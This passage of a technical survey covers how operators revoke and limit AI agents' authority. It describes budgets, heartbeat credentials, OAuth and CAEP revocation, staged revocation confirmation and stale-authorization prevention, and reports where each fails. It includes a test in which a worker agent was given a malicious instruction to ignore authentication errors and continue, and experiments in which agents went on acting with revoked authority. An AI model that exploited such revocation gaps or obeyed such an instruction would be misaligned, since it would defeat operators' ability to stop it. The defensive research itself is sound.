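A limit on the number of operations does not limit how much harm each one does. A limit of fifty may be harmless when an agent is reading old drawings but could let it empty the project's account when it is making payments. Parakhin concedes that a hostile agent could choose its last *n* operations to do the most damage.

Dangerous operations can use up more of the limit than safe ones. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed a similar scheme for secret documents, in which riskier access would require more "risk tokens". If the construction company gives each worker 50 points and deducts 1 for a read and 25 for a deposit, a worker can pay at most two deposits after the revocation. For payments, the company could also limit the total amount of money instead of the number of operations.

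In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a more elaborate version for AI agents. An agent starts with little authority and leases more when it needs it, and each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. They suggest a weight of 1 for authority to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. A lease also uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a dangerous combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. An agent with one of the three uses budget at 1.5 times the normal rate, and an agent with two uses it at 3 times the normal rate. It cannot lease the third, however much budget it has.

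The scheme deducts from the budget for each minute the agent holds authority, not for each operation, so a fast agent can still do a great deal within a minute. It is only a proposal so far, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work. They deliberately base their weights on what an operation can change, not on how confidential the data is. Reading next year's bid prices therefore has the same weight as reading a public drawing, though the mark for sensitive data can increase the deduction. A company that adopts weights has to decide for itself which reads are dangerous, and if it decides wrongly, the budget has little effect.

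### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Leases and budgets expire separately for each agent, but a company may want all of an orchestrating agent's workers to stop when it stops that agent. Deochake's heartbeat-bound credentials do this without sending the workers a message. The parent agent issues a heartbeat at regular intervals, which is a short signed statement containing the number of the current interval.

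When a worker calls a tool, the gateway sends it a random number. The worker signs that number together with a recent heartbeat from its parent. The gateway then checks both signatures, checks that the worker's credential belongs to this parent, and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It can do this without a network connection if it has already stored the parent's public key. Once the parent stops, it issues no new heartbeats and the old ones expire.

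#### The window

With Deochake's recommended settings, a parent issues a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and a gateway accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old. Suppose the parent issues a heartbeat at 0 seconds and the operator stops it a moment later. The gateway accepts that heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, so the worker can continue until 40 seconds. In general, the window is at most

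*W* + *h* + *ε*,

where *W* is the permitted age of 30 seconds, *h* the interval of 10 seconds and *ε* the largest difference between the clocks.

In the test with five GPT-4o-mini workers, Deochake used a shorter limit of 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, the workers made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and then none. Workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made the 175 calls mentioned earlier, and would have continued for most of an hour had the test not ended. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference comes entirely from the length of the window. Deochake's headline 90-fold improvement over OAuth also comes from window length, since it compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold.

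A heartbeat is a limit on time, like a lease, so a faster worker can perform more operations before it expires. At 100 calls a second, a worker could perform 4,000 operations in 40 seconds, and 200 such workers could perform 800,000. The company could cap that number by combining heartbeats with a budget.

The gateway enforces the rule, so it works even if the worker doesn't cooperate. In one test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried ten more calls after its heartbeat had expired, and all ten failed. When safeguards ran only inside the agent, the same instruction led to 20 successful calls.

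#### Clocks

If a gateway's clock runs behind, old heartbeats look newer than they are and the window grows. In Deochake's tests, a lag of 30 seconds lengthened the window from 40 to 70 seconds. If the clock runs ahead, heartbeats look too old and the gateway refuses healthy agents. An ordinary uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take over two weeks to reach a 30-second error. Gray and Cheriton's leases have the same weakness, since a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server.

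For settings without reliable clocks, Deochake tested numbered heartbeats. A gateway accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last one it received, by no more than a set amount.

#### What a lost heartbeat does to healthy agents

A gateway can't tell a stopped parent from a broken connection, so a healthy fleet freezes if heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work.

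Occasional losses do little harm, because a worker has to miss several heartbeats in a row before gateways refuse its attempts. In a simulation with 100 workers, gateways wrongly refused 0.15 percent of attempts when 10 percent of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24 percent when 30 percent were lost. But the simulation treats each loss as independent, and a real outage usually causes many losses in a row. Workers can also pass heartbeats to one another. When each worker forwarded them to three others, about 11 percent of attempts failed because some workers had no connection to the rest, but none failed when each worker forwarded them to five others.

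Deochake suggests sending heartbeats over several routes, adding a grace period, or having the parent issue heartbeats in advance. Using several routes only adds some traffic. The other two lengthen the window for stale authority, although Deochake says they don't weaken safety. A grace period of two intervals adds 20 seconds, and heartbeats issued in advance stay usable after the parent has stopped. The operator can cancel these heartbeats early by replacing the parent's key, but the gateways then have to be told over the network, which the design was meant to avoid.

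#### What stops the heartbeat

A heartbeat shows only that the parent is still running. If the administrator removes the contractor from the permission service, the orchestrating agent doesn't stop by itself, and its workers keep receiving valid heartbeats. Some mechanism has to relay the revocation to the parent, and the time this takes is added to the 40 seconds.

The parent can also stop a single worker by no longer sending it heartbeats. This protection is weak, because all workers receive the same heartbeat and any of them could pass a copy to the excluded one. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake keeps that key in protected hardware.

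A heartbeat also doesn't stop work that no longer uses the credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may already have used a token to create another token or start a job that never checks the original again, so the original's expiry blocks only direct use of that token. A deposit already in the payment queue would still go out.

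## Sending revocations to every gateway and confirming that they took effect

Because a token can take an hour to expire, many systems also send revocations to the gateways. The sender gets a success response, but under most current standards it can arrive before any gateway has started refusing calls. To find out whether the contractor's agents have stopped, the construction company needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems where the agents' actions take effect.

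### Revoking tokens where they were issued

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens and gateways accept them. An agent usually holds an access token, which it shows to gateways, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program cancels a token it no longer needs. The program sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it and returns HTTP status code 200. Servers must support this for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens.

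A 200 response to a revocation request proves only that the string the server received is not a valid token. The server also returns 200 for a string that was never valid, so if a script accidentally cuts off the last character of a worker's token, the revocation appears to succeed but the real token still works. The server accepts a revocation request only from the program to which it issued the token. An orchestrating agent's software can therefore revoke the tokens it was issued when a job ends, but the administrator needs another way to stop an agent that doesn't cooperate.

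Whether a revocation at the server takes effect at the gateway depends on the type of token. The gateway checks only the signature and expiry time of a self-contained token, so revoking it at the server has no effect at the gateway. Other tokens are only references to a record at the server, which the gateway has to look up each time. OAuth calls this lookup introspection. A positive answer proves that the server accepted the token as valid when it replied.

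Introspection adds a request to every call, much like a fully fresh permission check. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, supports neither introspection nor OAuth revocation. Microsoft considers the extra request too much overhead at its scale, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security firm ERNW.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request to revoke all of a user's tokens. A company's identity provider could send it to every service the contractor uses. The receiving server must revoke the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. Revoking access tokens is optional because self-contained ones may be impossible to revoke.

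The server's response, code 204, means only that the revocation has begun. Twenty workers with self-contained tokens could continue until those tokens expire. A second notice, sent when the server has finished, is optional too in Parecki's draft, and it describes only the server's own work, not what the gateways are doing. The draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF, which sets internet standards.

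### Sending events to other systems

The Shared Signals Framework lets a server send signed security events to subscribed systems. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event for the framework, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a new risk level. OpenID Foundation members approved the specifications as final on 2 September 2025, according to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

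A session-revoked event can identify a session, a user, a device or a combination of these. It can also give the time of the revocation separately from the time the server issued the event. In one of the specification's examples, these times are 168 seconds apart. A receiver could use this difference to work out how long agents had been using revoked authority before the server sent the event.

A single event that names the contractor can cover all twenty workers if their tokens all name the contractor as the user. If each worker has its own identity, the receiver also needs a record of which workers are acting for the contractor.

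The framework can deliver events by poll or by push, in which the server sends each event to the receiver. For push delivery, Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, tell the receiver to validate the event, store it and immediately return code 202. Any further processing should happen after the response, so that the sender isn't kept waiting. A 202 therefore proves that the receiver has accepted and stored the event, but not that it has enforced the revocation. Backman and colleagues also state that events "are not commands", so a receiver may ignore them.

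With poll delivery, the receiver asks for new events and acknowledges them in a later request. In *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, Backman, Jones and colleagues again recommend that the receiver acknowledge events before acting on them. The sender may delete an event once it is acknowledged, and may also discard events left uncollected for a long time. A receiver that returns after a long outage may therefore never get the contractor's revocation.

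*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, lists what products must support to work together. It requires senders to offer a way to test the connection, but does not require receivers to confirm that a gateway now refuses calls. A product can comply by supporting only one of three event types: revoked sessions, changed credentials or changes in a device's compliance. A company that wants to stop agents therefore has to check that the product it buys supports the revoked-session event.

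### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft built continuous access evaluation on CAEP. Without it, disabling an account and revoking its sessions stops only the refresh tokens, and according to Insinuator, existing access tokens can keep working for up to 90 minutes. With it, Entra ID sends an event to participating services such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. When the user's program next presents its token to one of them, the service finds the event, refuses the call and sends the program back to Entra ID for a new token.

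Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* documents a delay of up to 15 minutes for critical events such as a disabled account, a password reset or an explicit revocation. A change to group membership or to an access policy can take up to a day to take effect, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator who removes the contractor from a group should therefore also revoke their sessions, as Microsoft advises for urgent changes.

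Rules about network location apply instantly, without waiting for a message to arrive. The service already has a copy of the rule and can read the caller's address.

Insinuator measured the delays by sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it, and did this three times for each combination of service and event. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange frequently took up to 5 minutes, and Microsoft Graph, a common interface to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. At 100 calls a second, an agent could make 30,000 in 5 minutes. Three measurements are too few to establish a maximum, but the results fit Microsoft's limit of 15 minutes.

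Most Microsoft resources don't take part. Insinuator requested tokens for them and found support in 33 of the 740 it could inspect. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of support. Coverage has grown somewhat. Wong (2025) announced the feature for Azure DevOps, where access could previously last up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account.

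The protection also works only if the program requests a token that events can revoke, and someone with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary one instead. Outside companies have no public interface for joining the scheme, so the construction company couldn't connect its own payment gateway. Microsoft excludes guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors.

Because Microsoft relies on events to end access, it lets the access tokens in this scheme last up to 28 hours instead of about one. Insinuator found the longer lifetime at 7 of the 33 resources. If an event is lost or a change doesn't trigger one, the longer lifetime gives the agent more time to use its old authority. Administrators can restore the shorter lifetime by setting a policy on how often users must sign in, so that expiry still limits access when no event arrives.

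Disabling an account by mistake is also slow to undo. If an administrator disables an account and enables it again right away, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to treat it as enabled and Exchange takes 35 to 40, according to Microsoft. Revoking the wrong person's sessions is less serious, because that person can sign in again.

A successful revocation command in Entra ID proves only that the old refresh tokens no longer work. Customers can't observe the events that Entra ID sends to the services, so to confirm enforcement the company has to call the service with an old token and see whether it refuses the token. Even if the service refuses it, another server of the same service might still accept it, as happened with Google's deleted keys.

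### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang, in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender puts a signed event in a durable queue.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the event.
- **C3:** The receiver has verified the event and stored it durably.
- **C4:** Every gateway on the list has stored an instruction to refuse the revoked authority and has issued a receipt.
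- **C5:** No effect has come through any of these gateways during a set period after the revocation.

Let *G* be the list of gateways and *W* the period of observation. The revocation is complete if

C0 holds, and C4(*g*) and C5(*g*, *W*) hold for every gateway *g* in *G*.

The condition leaves out C1 to C3 because they record only the message's progress. C4 requires a receipt that identifies the gateway, the permission, the event, its arrival route and when the gateway applied it.

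C5 needs evidence that doesn't come from the gateway, since a faulty gateway could issue a receipt and still let calls through. For the contractor's agents, the company would check the payment system's own ledger for new deposits. Even a complete revocation provides no evidence about a gateway missing from the list or calls made after the period ends.

These stages make it easier to compare the success responses:

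| Response | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| OAuth revocation, code 200 | C0, if the server received the right token |
| Global Token Revocation, code 204 | the server has accepted the request and started on C0 |
| Global Token Revocation, optional completion notice | C0 for all of the user's tokens |
| Shared Signals push, code 202 | C2, and C3 if the receiver follows the standard |
| Shared Signals poll, acknowledgement | C2, and C3 if the receiver follows the standard |
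| Entra ID, successful revocation command | C0 for refresh tokens |
| Refusal of a test call | enforcement at the one server that answered |

None of them establishes C4 for a whole set of gateways.

### Why the first four stages cannot settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that no observer who sees only C0 to C3 can reliably tell a complete revocation from an incomplete one. The proof compares two possible runs.

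In both runs, the issuer records the contractor's revocation, the sender queues the event, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In one run, the receiver then passes the event to every gateway, and the gateways refuse all further calls. In the other, the link between the receiver and one gateway fails, and a worker pays a deposit through that gateway.

The records for C0 to C3 are identical in the two runs, so the observer has to give the same answer for both. "Complete" is wrong for the run with the deposit, and "incomplete" is wrong for the run in which every gateway refused. More detailed logs from the issuer or the receiver don't help, because the difference arises only after the receiver has stored the event.

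An observer does not need receipts if the system provides another guarantee, such as leases on the gateways' cached authority. Once the last lease expires, the company can assume that every gateway has stopped accepting the contractor's agents, even if no revocation events arrived.

### The test with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues deliberately created the second run on 16 cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. The others ran the identity server Keycloak and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a controller that caused the fault. Receiver A was responsible for gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B for gateways 5 to 8.

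The experiment consisted of blocks with three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** The test ended a Keycloak session, waited until all eight gateways had issued receipts, and then made 225 calls with the revoked authority.
2. **Fault.** The test did the same, but a firewall rule on receiver B's machine blocked its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and calls could still reach all eight gateways.
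3. **Recovery.** The controller removed the rule. Once the missing receipts had arrived, the test made the 225 calls again.

Half the blocks ran the fault and recovery phases before normal delivery. Each call that got through wrote a file or a database row, and separate checks of the file service and the database counted these writes.

Under normal delivery and after recovery, the gateways refused every call and nothing was written. During the fault, receiver B returned code 202 and stored the event, but its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and all of those calls took effect. The result was the same in each of the 30 blocks, and in another 30 on a newly built set of machines.

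In the test, 112 of 225 calls (49.78 percent) got through, but the test's layout determined that share. The program assigned calls to the eight gateways in rotation, and the fault cut off four of the gateways. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been about a quarter. The figure therefore does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that real identity software can report successful delivery in the usual way while half the gateways still accept revoked authority.

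Liu and colleagues repeated the test on one machine using different software: the policy engine OPA and the fault injector Toxiproxy. This time the fault stopped updates to the engine that guarded the files. All 112 file calls succeeded, while the engine that guarded the database refused all 113 database calls. A receipt that arrived after the fault ended did not change the verdict, because the files had already been written.

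In a test of polling as a repair, a receiver that polled for events passed the revocation to its gateway, which then refused all calls. But polling could not recover an event that another receiver had already acknowledged after a push, because Keycloak no longer held it for delivery. A repair system should therefore respond to missing gateway receipts, or the sender should keep the event pending until those receipts arrive.

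### An agent that keeps working

The calls in the eight-gateway test came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to what happens. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use tools, on ten tasks with files and databases. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini. After the agent's first tool call, they revoked its authority and withheld the call's result until two receivers had verified the revocation event.

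| | Normal delivery | Partial delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

When the gateways refused its calls, the agent soon gave up, making fewer than two later calls per active run. Under partial delivery, it carried on with its task and made about 19 such calls per active run. The gap between 31 and 344 therefore partly reflects how the agent responds to a refusal. A more persistent agent might have made many more attempts under normal delivery, but the gateways would have had to refuse those too.

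Stale authority also didn't always lead to harm. In four of the 20 runs with partial delivery, the agent stopped or made only calls that changed nothing. Across all 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, the agent completed its task only four times. The experiment therefore shows what an agent may do with stale authority, but it provides little evidence about more capable agents, which could cause more effects, both useful and harmful, with the same number of calls.

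### What confirmation costs

Liu and colleagues built a program that collects the receipts and effect records. It reports a revocation as complete only if every gateway has sent a receipt, the observation period has ended, and the records show a refusal and no effect for every expected call. If a call gets through, later receipts can't turn the result into a success.

In eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation, this program made no mistakes. A rule that accepts C3 as completion gave seven false positives, and a rule that accepts C4 gave five. These counts are not error rates, because the event reached C3 in all eight cases and the C3 rule was bound to be wrong in the seven incomplete ones.

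The program reached a verdict within about 25 milliseconds in nearly all assessments, even with 10,000 calls to examine. Storing the evidence took longer, at 3.8 seconds for receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds for the records of 10,000 calls, or about one millisecond per call. Twenty agents each attempting 100 calls a second would produce records about twice as fast as the program could store them. Liu and colleagues suggest writing records in batches or using a different store.

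#### A repair method that went over its limit

Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of spreading revocations in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. Before the main comparison, they set requirements for speed, availability, verifiable records and traffic, including a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. They then cut off part of the fleet from the operator's direct messages.

Only two approaches met every requirement when 20 percent of the gateways were cut off. In the first, log polling, gateways regularly read a signed list of revocations. In the second, push and repair, the sender notifies gateways directly, and any that miss the message can get it from other gateways or a readable log.

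| Gateways cut off | Method | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push and repair | 0.877 | 8.001 | yes |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 | yes |
| 50% | Push and repair | 1.663 | 9.501 | no |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.549 | 6.001 | yes |

Push and repair failed at 50 percent because it needed too many messages, and Liu and colleagues report this as a negative result. The outcome depends heavily on the chosen limits, which allow 50 stale calls per gateway but not one and a half extra messages. Across 1,000 gateways, push and repair used 3,500 more messages than log polling and prevented nearly 49,000 stale calls. A company that protects payments would probably accept the extra messages.

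The requirements also put expiring credentials at a disadvantage. A cache with a 60-second TTL would have stopped the contractor's agents within a minute, but it failed because a gateway that lets authority expire never receives a revocation and so has no record of one. Checking with the server on every request used 600 messages per gateway. All ten methods were simplified models, so the comparison doesn't rank real products.

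#### A workload result that did not hold up

Liu and colleagues tested whether paying more attention to risky operations would reduce harm, as an earlier model had suggested. They used records from 204 MCPMark runs containing 3,436 tool calls, and required a reduction of at least 30 percent on two measures compared with treating all operations alike.

The risk-based method missed both targets and did slightly worse on average, scoring 0.0875 higher on the main measure of harm (95 percent interval −0.2820 to 0.5341). The interval includes both a benefit and a loss, so the test doesn't show that the method is worse. The agents also completed few tasks (4 of 120 with files and 24 of 84 with databases), so the records are weak evidence about how competent fleets behave.

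### Gateways that no message can reach

Repair works in the simulation because gateways cut off from the operator can still receive messages by another route. If every route is closed, retries, polling and additional receivers all fail. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change when messages may be delayed without limit.

If a gateway doesn't return a receipt, the administrator knows that it may still be accepting revoked permissions. The orchestrating software can pause risky calls until the receipt arrives, or send them through a system that checks current permissions. If the payment system is still reachable, the administrator can also make it reject orders from that gateway. None of these measures changes the gateway itself, and an order that the payment provider has already accepted may still go through.

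A gateway that cannot receive revocations can protect itself only with a rule it already has. It can let its cached authority expire, or it can refuse calls when it has gone too long without current information. Either rule also stops healthy agents during an outage.

A Shared Signals receiver can check its connection to the sender by requesting a test event, but this doesn't test the connection between the receiver and its gateways. In the eight-gateway experiment, receiver B would have passed because its connection to Keycloak worked throughout, even though the break was between the receiver and its gateways. Each gateway therefore needs its own timer, which restarts only when a fresh signed message reaches that gateway. Calls then stop after a break anywhere along the route, as they do with Deochake's heartbeats.

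## Keeping a permission valid from the check to the action

Even if a gateway receives every revocation on time and uses a linearizable check, it can let through an operation that no longer has permission, because permissions can change between the check and the operation. Suppose the contractor's worker is about to pay a deposit. The gateway sends its check at 10:00:00.0 and receives a correct "yes" a tenth of a second later. The administrator's revocation commits at 10:00:00.2, and the payment goes through at 10:00:00.3. A faster check would shorten this gap, but to close it, the system has to treat the check and the payment as one step.

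### Two transfers and one budget

A permission can also go stale without being revoked, because the agents' own actions can change the facts it was based on. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example. A team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two of its agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Both checks run while the total is still 9 and return "yes", which is correct at that moment. Both transfers then commit, bringing the team's total to 11.

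The database detects no conflict because one transfer changes Alice's balance and the other changes Bob's. The application reads the team's total, passes it to the policy engine with the request, and waits for approval before starting the transfer. Because the read finishes before the transfer starts, the database has no record that the transfer depended on a total of 9. Adding the transfers to the total doesn't cause a conflict either, because each one adds 1, taking the total from 9 to 11.

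Peng and Wu call this failure "stale authorization" and use "policy state" to mean the facts a system looks up to apply a policy. Rules about daily spending, stock, past refunds or pending approvals need policy state, but a rule against transfers above 10 credits does not, because the request contains the amount. The contractor's right to make payments can also be part of the policy state, so the same analysis covers revocations.

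### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu propose a correctness condition called policy-state serializability. Operations may overlap, but some one-at-a-time order of them must produce the same effects and the same final policy state as the real run. In that order, each decision must be the one the policy gives on the state just before the operation. Each allowed operation takes effect at its place in the order, and each denied operation changes nothing. The order must also respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began comes first.

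Let *S*ᵢ be the policy state just before operation *i*, and *req*ᵢ the request. *Q*ᵢ reads the facts that the policy needs, *P*ᵢ is the policy, and *E*ᵢ is the effect on the policy state. The decision is

*d*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ(*req*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ, *req*ᵢ)),

and the next state is

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ, *req*ᵢ) if *d*ᵢ is "allow", and *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ if *d*ᵢ is "deny".

In the example, *S*₁ is 9 credits. The first transfer would bring the total to 10, so the policy allows it and *S*₂ is 10. The second would bring it to 11, so the policy denies it and *S*₃ stays at 10. Swapping the two transfers only changes which agent is refused. No order allows both, so a run in which both commit violates the condition.

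This resembles external consistency but applies only to the facts that policies read, so unrelated parts of the database need no coordination. If the contractor's revocation goes through the same system, the system either orders each payment before the revocation or refuses it.

### How MasuGate joins the check to the effect

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate, which sits between the agents and the database. Whoever runs the database writes a contract listing the facts policies may read, the effects agents may request, and the scopes each of them touches. A scope is a name for a piece of policy state, such as `team-budget:research`. Reading the team's spending and making a transfer both use this scope, so MasuGate can detect that the transfers from Alice's and Bob's accounts conflict.

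1. An agent requests a transfer, and MasuGate works out which scopes the operation needs.
2. MasuGate locks those scopes. The prototype uses locks in its own process and in the PostgreSQL database.
3. It evaluates the policy on the current state, inside a database transaction.
4. If the policy allows the transfer, MasuGate commits the transfer and the new spending total in that same transaction. If not, it records the refusal and changes nothing else.

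The second transfer has to wait at step 2 until it gets the lock. By then the total is already 10, so the policy denies the transfer. The agent receives only the outcome, not an approval it could reuse later.

The locks work only if they cover everything that matters. Let *R*ₚ be the scopes the policy reads, *R*ₑ the scopes the effect reads, and *W*ₑ the scopes the effect changes. The contract must ensure that

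*R*ₚ ∪ *R*ₑ ∪ *W*ₑ ⊆ the locked scopes.

If the contract leaves out a scope, the guarantee breaks and MasuGate cannot detect the omission, whereas an unnecessary scope only makes some operations wait. Policies must also be written in a small language without loops or calls to outside code, because MasuGate must be able to list in advance what each policy may read.

A single lock around every operation would be a simpler way to get the same guarantee, but unrelated teams would then wait for one another. Writing the policy directly into the database transaction would also be simpler, but each policy change would then require changing the code that moves the money. Peng and Wu tried five changes to a spending policy. With MasuGate, these took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version, so a mistake in most of the lines can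 no longer damage the payment code.

### An approval that goes stale while it waits

Human review can stretch the gap between the check and the action from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the construction company has a deposit budget of $10,000 for the project and has spent $9,000. At 10:00, worker A asks to pay a $1,000 deposit that needs a manager's approval. At 10:20, worker B pays another $1,000 deposit that needs no approval, which uses up the budget. At 11:00, the manager approves A's payment, based on a request that still shows $9,000 spent.

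If the system treats the approval as final, the company spends $11,000. If it checks the budget again at 11:00, it refuses a payment that the manager has just approved. The refusal satisfies policy-state serializability, which covers only finished operations and doesn't guarantee that an approved one will go through. But the refusal wastes the manager's time, and somebody has to deal with the supplier.

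With a reservation, MasuGate sets aside $1,000 when A's request goes to the manager. It immediately refuses B's request at 10:20 because no money is available, and A's payment goes through at 11:00. If the manager rejects A's request, the money returns to the budget, but B has already been refused unnecessarily. MasuGate can also place a hold on the whole budget scope, so that B waits until the manager decides.

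A reservation can preserve an amount of money or stock, but not the contractor's right to spend it. If the administrator revokes that right at 10:40, the $1,000 is still reserved at 11:00. The contract therefore has to distinguish quantities, which MasuGate can reserve, from facts such as the contractor's right to spend, which it must check again when the payment commits.

### Correctness and cost in the tests

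Peng and Wu tested the prototype on one computer and repeated most experiments with five random seeds. In the main correctness test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the application sent the spending total to the policy engine Cedar with each request, an average of 80.8 transfers committed, and as many as 31 in a run relied on a stale "yes", although Cedar decided correctly on the totals it received. A direct check without coordination averaged 79.4 commits, with up to 30 stale decisions in a run. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and both modes of MasuGate each committed exactly 50.

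The speed test used 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 scopes. With no extra work inside the protected step, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, as many as the hand-written transaction, while the global lock handled about 102. When each transfer took another 10 milliseconds, the global lock fell to 52.7 a second because all the transfers had to queue. MasuGate still handled 86.4, about 7 percent fewer than the hand-written transaction. Its reservation mode was slower, at about 64, because it kept records of reservations that this test didn't need.

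These rates are low enough that a single agent making 100 calls a second would overload the prototype. Peng and Wu attribute the low rates to overhead that all the methods share, such as Python code, database sessions and record-keeping, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the rates themselves.

The approval experiment used 64 clients with up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten waited a second for approval, while other transfers competed for the same budgets.

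| Method | Approvals that went stale | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait, 8 teams | Same, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock, kept during the wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, released and rechecked | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate, rechecked | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservation | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The 100 percent figures show that rechecking doesn't protect an approval when somebody else wants the same money. They don't predict how often real approvals would go stale, because the workload was designed to create competition. Holds and reservations protected every approval, but in the busiest setting little unrelated work finished within the second, which Peng and Wu blame on queueing in the prototype. Real managers take much longer than a second, so reservations would also tie up budgets for longer.

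The last experiment simulated purchasing with scripted agents and no language model. Each of 256 purchases had to stay within an agent's daily cost limit, a team budget and the available stock, and a fifth of them needed approval. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two tools for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent.

| System | Purchases committed | Valid | Relied on a stale decision |
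|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate, either mode | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its cost guard checks and charges that limit in a single step. The team budgets and the stock were outside that step, and one of each ended up invalid in every run. A company buying such a tool should ask which limits it enforces in a single step, since it may do this for only one of several.

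### Older definitions of a safe check

Researchers studied stale permissions well before AI agents. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) considers groups whose members read encrypted files offline. Each member's machine keeps a copy of the membership data and refreshes it from a server from time to time. A machine without a secure clock can refresh after a set number of uses, which is an early form of the operation budget.

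They define two main properties. Let φ₁ mean that a refresh before the request confirmed the permission, and φ₂ that a refresh after the request did. In both cases, any other refresh since the request must have confirmed it too. Then

- weak stale-safety: at all times, perform → (φ₁ or φ₂);
- strong stale-safety: at all times, perform → φ₂.

A timely version of each also limits how long ago the refresh and the request may have been.

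Suppose the server removes a member just after the member's machine refreshes. Under the weak property, the member can still open a file that was in the group at the last refresh, but not one that somebody added later. Krishnan and colleagues consider the old file a lesser problem because the member already had access to it. Zanzibar's tokens are based on the same judgement. Krishnan and colleagues warn against relying on the weak property for writes. A removed member could add malicious code to the group, and others might run it before the server can undo the change.

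Payments would therefore need at least the strong property, but even that is not enough. The deposit at the start of this section satisfied it, because the gateway confirmed the permission after the worker's request and before the money moved, but the permission was revoked between the confirmation and the payment. Policy-state serializability rules this out because it requires the decision to be valid under the policy state at the moment the action takes effect.

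### Facts that were never true together

Many permissions depend on facts from different sources, and a system can find each fact valid even though they were never all valid at the same time. In *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, Lee and Winslett (2006) point out that systems that collect credentials over a long period have no consistent view of any single moment. Suppose the company requires its contractor to have a licence and insurance. It verifies the licence at 9:00, the licensing office revokes it at 9:30, and an insurer issues the insurance at 10:00. Each document was valid when the company checked it, but the contractor never held both at the same time. Lee and Winslett show that the most intuitive notion of consistency can fail to provide even basic safety, and they propose stricter ones.

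Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (2011), moved the checks to the moment of commit. Their protocol extends two-phase commit, in which a coordinator checks that every database is ready before any of them commits. The extended protocol also checks that the credentials and policies behind the transaction are still valid. The weaker of its two levels requires all the databases involved to use the same version of the policy, but that version could be outdated. A company that wants revocations to take effect therefore needs the stricter level, which requires the latest version.

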